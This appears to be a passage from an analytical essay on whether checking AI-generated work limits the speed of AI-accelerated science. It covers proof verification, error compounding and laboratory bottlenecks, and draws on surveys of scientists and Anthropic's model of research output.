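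Agents can check arguments written in ordinary language too. Google DeepMind describes a system, Aletheia, in which one component writes a proof and another looks for flaws and sends it back for revision. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge, the best result of any entrant. This kind of review also seems to help outside mathematics. Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that Anthropic's research assistant was noticeably more accurate with a function that reviewed its output, although researchers still had to check carefully.

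Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. In the last two rows of the table, a second check with independent errors reduces the reading from 356 hours to 57, but one that repeats 60% of the first check's false acceptances reduces it only to 234. This is a good reason to prefer a second check of a different kind, such as running the code, over another model's opinion of the text. A second check is still useful when the errors overlap, since it saves a third of the reading.

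People also don't check everything equally. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. This is a rough measure of checking, because a follow-up could also ask for clarification or revision, and scientists can check an answer without telling ChatGPT. But it suggests that they save their attention for the harder cases.

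### Building on results nobody has checked

Errors accumulate quickly when one result depends on another. If a project relies on ten results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 60%. If each result is 66% likely to be good, as in the first row of the table, that chance falls below 2%. Long chains of reasoning therefore need much better checking than a typical automatic filter provides.

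But in some research, work can continue before each step has been checked. An agent tuning a training program can keep a doubtful change, carry on, and drop it later if a larger test goes badly. It can also test a batch of changes together, as Karpathy did, which takes far less computing than testing each one separately. Building on unchecked work makes sense when a later test will probably expose a mistake and the mistake is easy to undo, but much less sense when the next step is manufacturing a chip or giving a drug to patients.

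A result may also be useful before anyone understands it, as the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis already is. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, predicts "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. For formally proved results, this would slow understanding and any progress that depends on reusing the ideas in a proof, but people could still rely on the theorems.

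People may also skip the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unverified work because the firms keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. Activity would then keep growing while hidden errors accumulate. So even on their account, a shortage of checking limits how much of the extra output is worth having, but doesn't necessarily slow anything a company measures.

### Laboratory science

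The argument that checking limits the speed of research looks strongest where a check requires growing cells or synthesising a compound. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

If an experiment is only partly informative, a lab may have to do this slow step twice. Suppose 2% of a lab's hypotheses are right, and an experiment supports 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. After a positive result, a hypothesis has a 14% chance of being right. A second positive result raises that to 57% if the two experiments' errors are independent, but the lab has to wait for the second experiment.

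The best survey evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 600 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, interviewed Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, and reports that nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

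Checking the AI's output also takes time. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu calls this a "verification tax" and was surprised by its size. But a scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking still gains more than five hours. For most of these scientists, reading and correcting AI output takes far less time than AI saves, and the experiments limit the speed of research more.

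These figures are respondents' own estimates, and measured speed-ups have often differed from perceived ones. Respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also did not measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though Codreanu thinks many are worth considering.

Discovery can continue even as the backlog grows. Suppose a lab can run 50 experiments a year and 2% of its hypotheses are right. If its experiments are reliable, it makes about one discovery a year. If AI helps it choose better hypotheses, so that 10% are right, it makes about five from the same 50 experiments. The speed of checking limits how many ideas the lab can test, but the number of discoveries also depends on what share of those ideas are right.

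There is some evidence that AI can help researchers choose what to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of the agent's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the agent were no better than Peltz at choosing drugs, both of the drugs that helped would have been among its three 30% of the time.

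In another case, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Co-Scientist took two days to suggest an explanation, and its first-ranked hypothesis matched their unpublished finding. Google DeepMind suggests that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. The team would still have needed experiments to confirm it, though probably fewer.

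AI could also make scientists choose worse experiments. About half of respondents to a survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A safe hypothesis is more likely to be right, but confirming it may teach people little.

Labs can run more tests in parallel, but this does not help when each test depends on the result of the one before. With 100 machines, a lab can run 100 month-long experiments in a month, but a sequence of ten still takes ten months. Robots don't remove this limit, because they don't make cells grow faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated labs can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

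### What full automation would change

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published in November, draws on about 207,000 research sessions to estimate how much AI could increase scientific output in different fields. The estimates come from an economic model rather than from observed output, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out. If scientists everywhere adopted today's AI, the model predicts about twice the output in computer science and statistics, but 1.41 times the output in chemistry. If AI did all the work that isn't physical, the model predicts that output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as mathematics and computer science, but three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time.

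The limit of 16 comes from the price of AI. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, explains that the model replaces an hour of a researcher's time, which costs $95, with 12 minutes of an agent's time, which costs $6. In the scenario, AI also does all the checking that does not require physical work. If people still had to spend a tenth of the original working time on checking, the gain would fall from 16-fold to about 6.4-fold under the bottleneck formula.

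For laboratory science, Anthropic's model gives a speed-up of three to four times, which is more than the bottleneck formula allows. If 40% of the work stays as slow as before, the speed-up can't exceed 2.5 times. 新智元 explains that scientists would move their freed time to the steps AI cannot do. That alone can't raise the speed-up above 2.5 times if every discovery needs as much laboratory work as before. In the model, researchers can presumably replace some experiments with faster work, for instance by using simulations to rule out hypotheses. How much laboratory work can be replaced this way varies a great deal, and it may matter more to laboratory science than how fast AI can write or analyse.

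### Compute and ideas

In AI research, people at the companies often name limits other than checking. 新智元 quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that only ideas and computing power now hold the work back, and that code stopped being the bottleneck long ago. This is one employee's remark, but it fits how such companies work. They can write many training methods in a day but can test only a few of them at full size.

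Whether this counts against the argument depends partly on what "checking" includes. Companies use large training runs to find out whether a method works, as biologists use experiments, so a shortage of computing power is often a shortage of checking. If "checking" includes every experiment, the argument covers most of empirical science but becomes much less surprising, since testing ideas has always been a large part of research. Catalini and colleagues defend a narrower version, which is more interesting because it predicts that people's time will run out first.

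A lack of good ideas can limit research before computing power or evaluation speed does. The two models in InnovationEval had a clear score to beat but fell well short of the published method. More computing power or a faster evaluator might have helped them reject bad ideas sooner, but would not have supplied a good one.

### Where the argument holds

Checking clearly limits the pace in much of biology and medicine, where the decisive test takes weeks or years and simulations can't yet replace it. Progress there is usually limited by laboratory capacity or the time biological processes take, not by a shortage of people to read the AI's output. The argument that human checking limits the pace fits best in research that has no reliable score, such as open-ended machine learning papers, where an expert has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. Agents can produce those papers for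 a few dollars each, and other agents still miss many of their flaws.

Checking does little to limit the speed of research in formally stated mathematics. A program can reject any number of bad proofs, so the pace of new theorems depends more on ideas and computing power. The same is true of code and circuits when a quick test measures what people want and stays reliable when an agent tries many candidates. Chip design falls in between, because an agent can quickly confirm that a new circuit does the same job as the old one, but the designers may have to wait for the finished chip to learn how much faster it runs.
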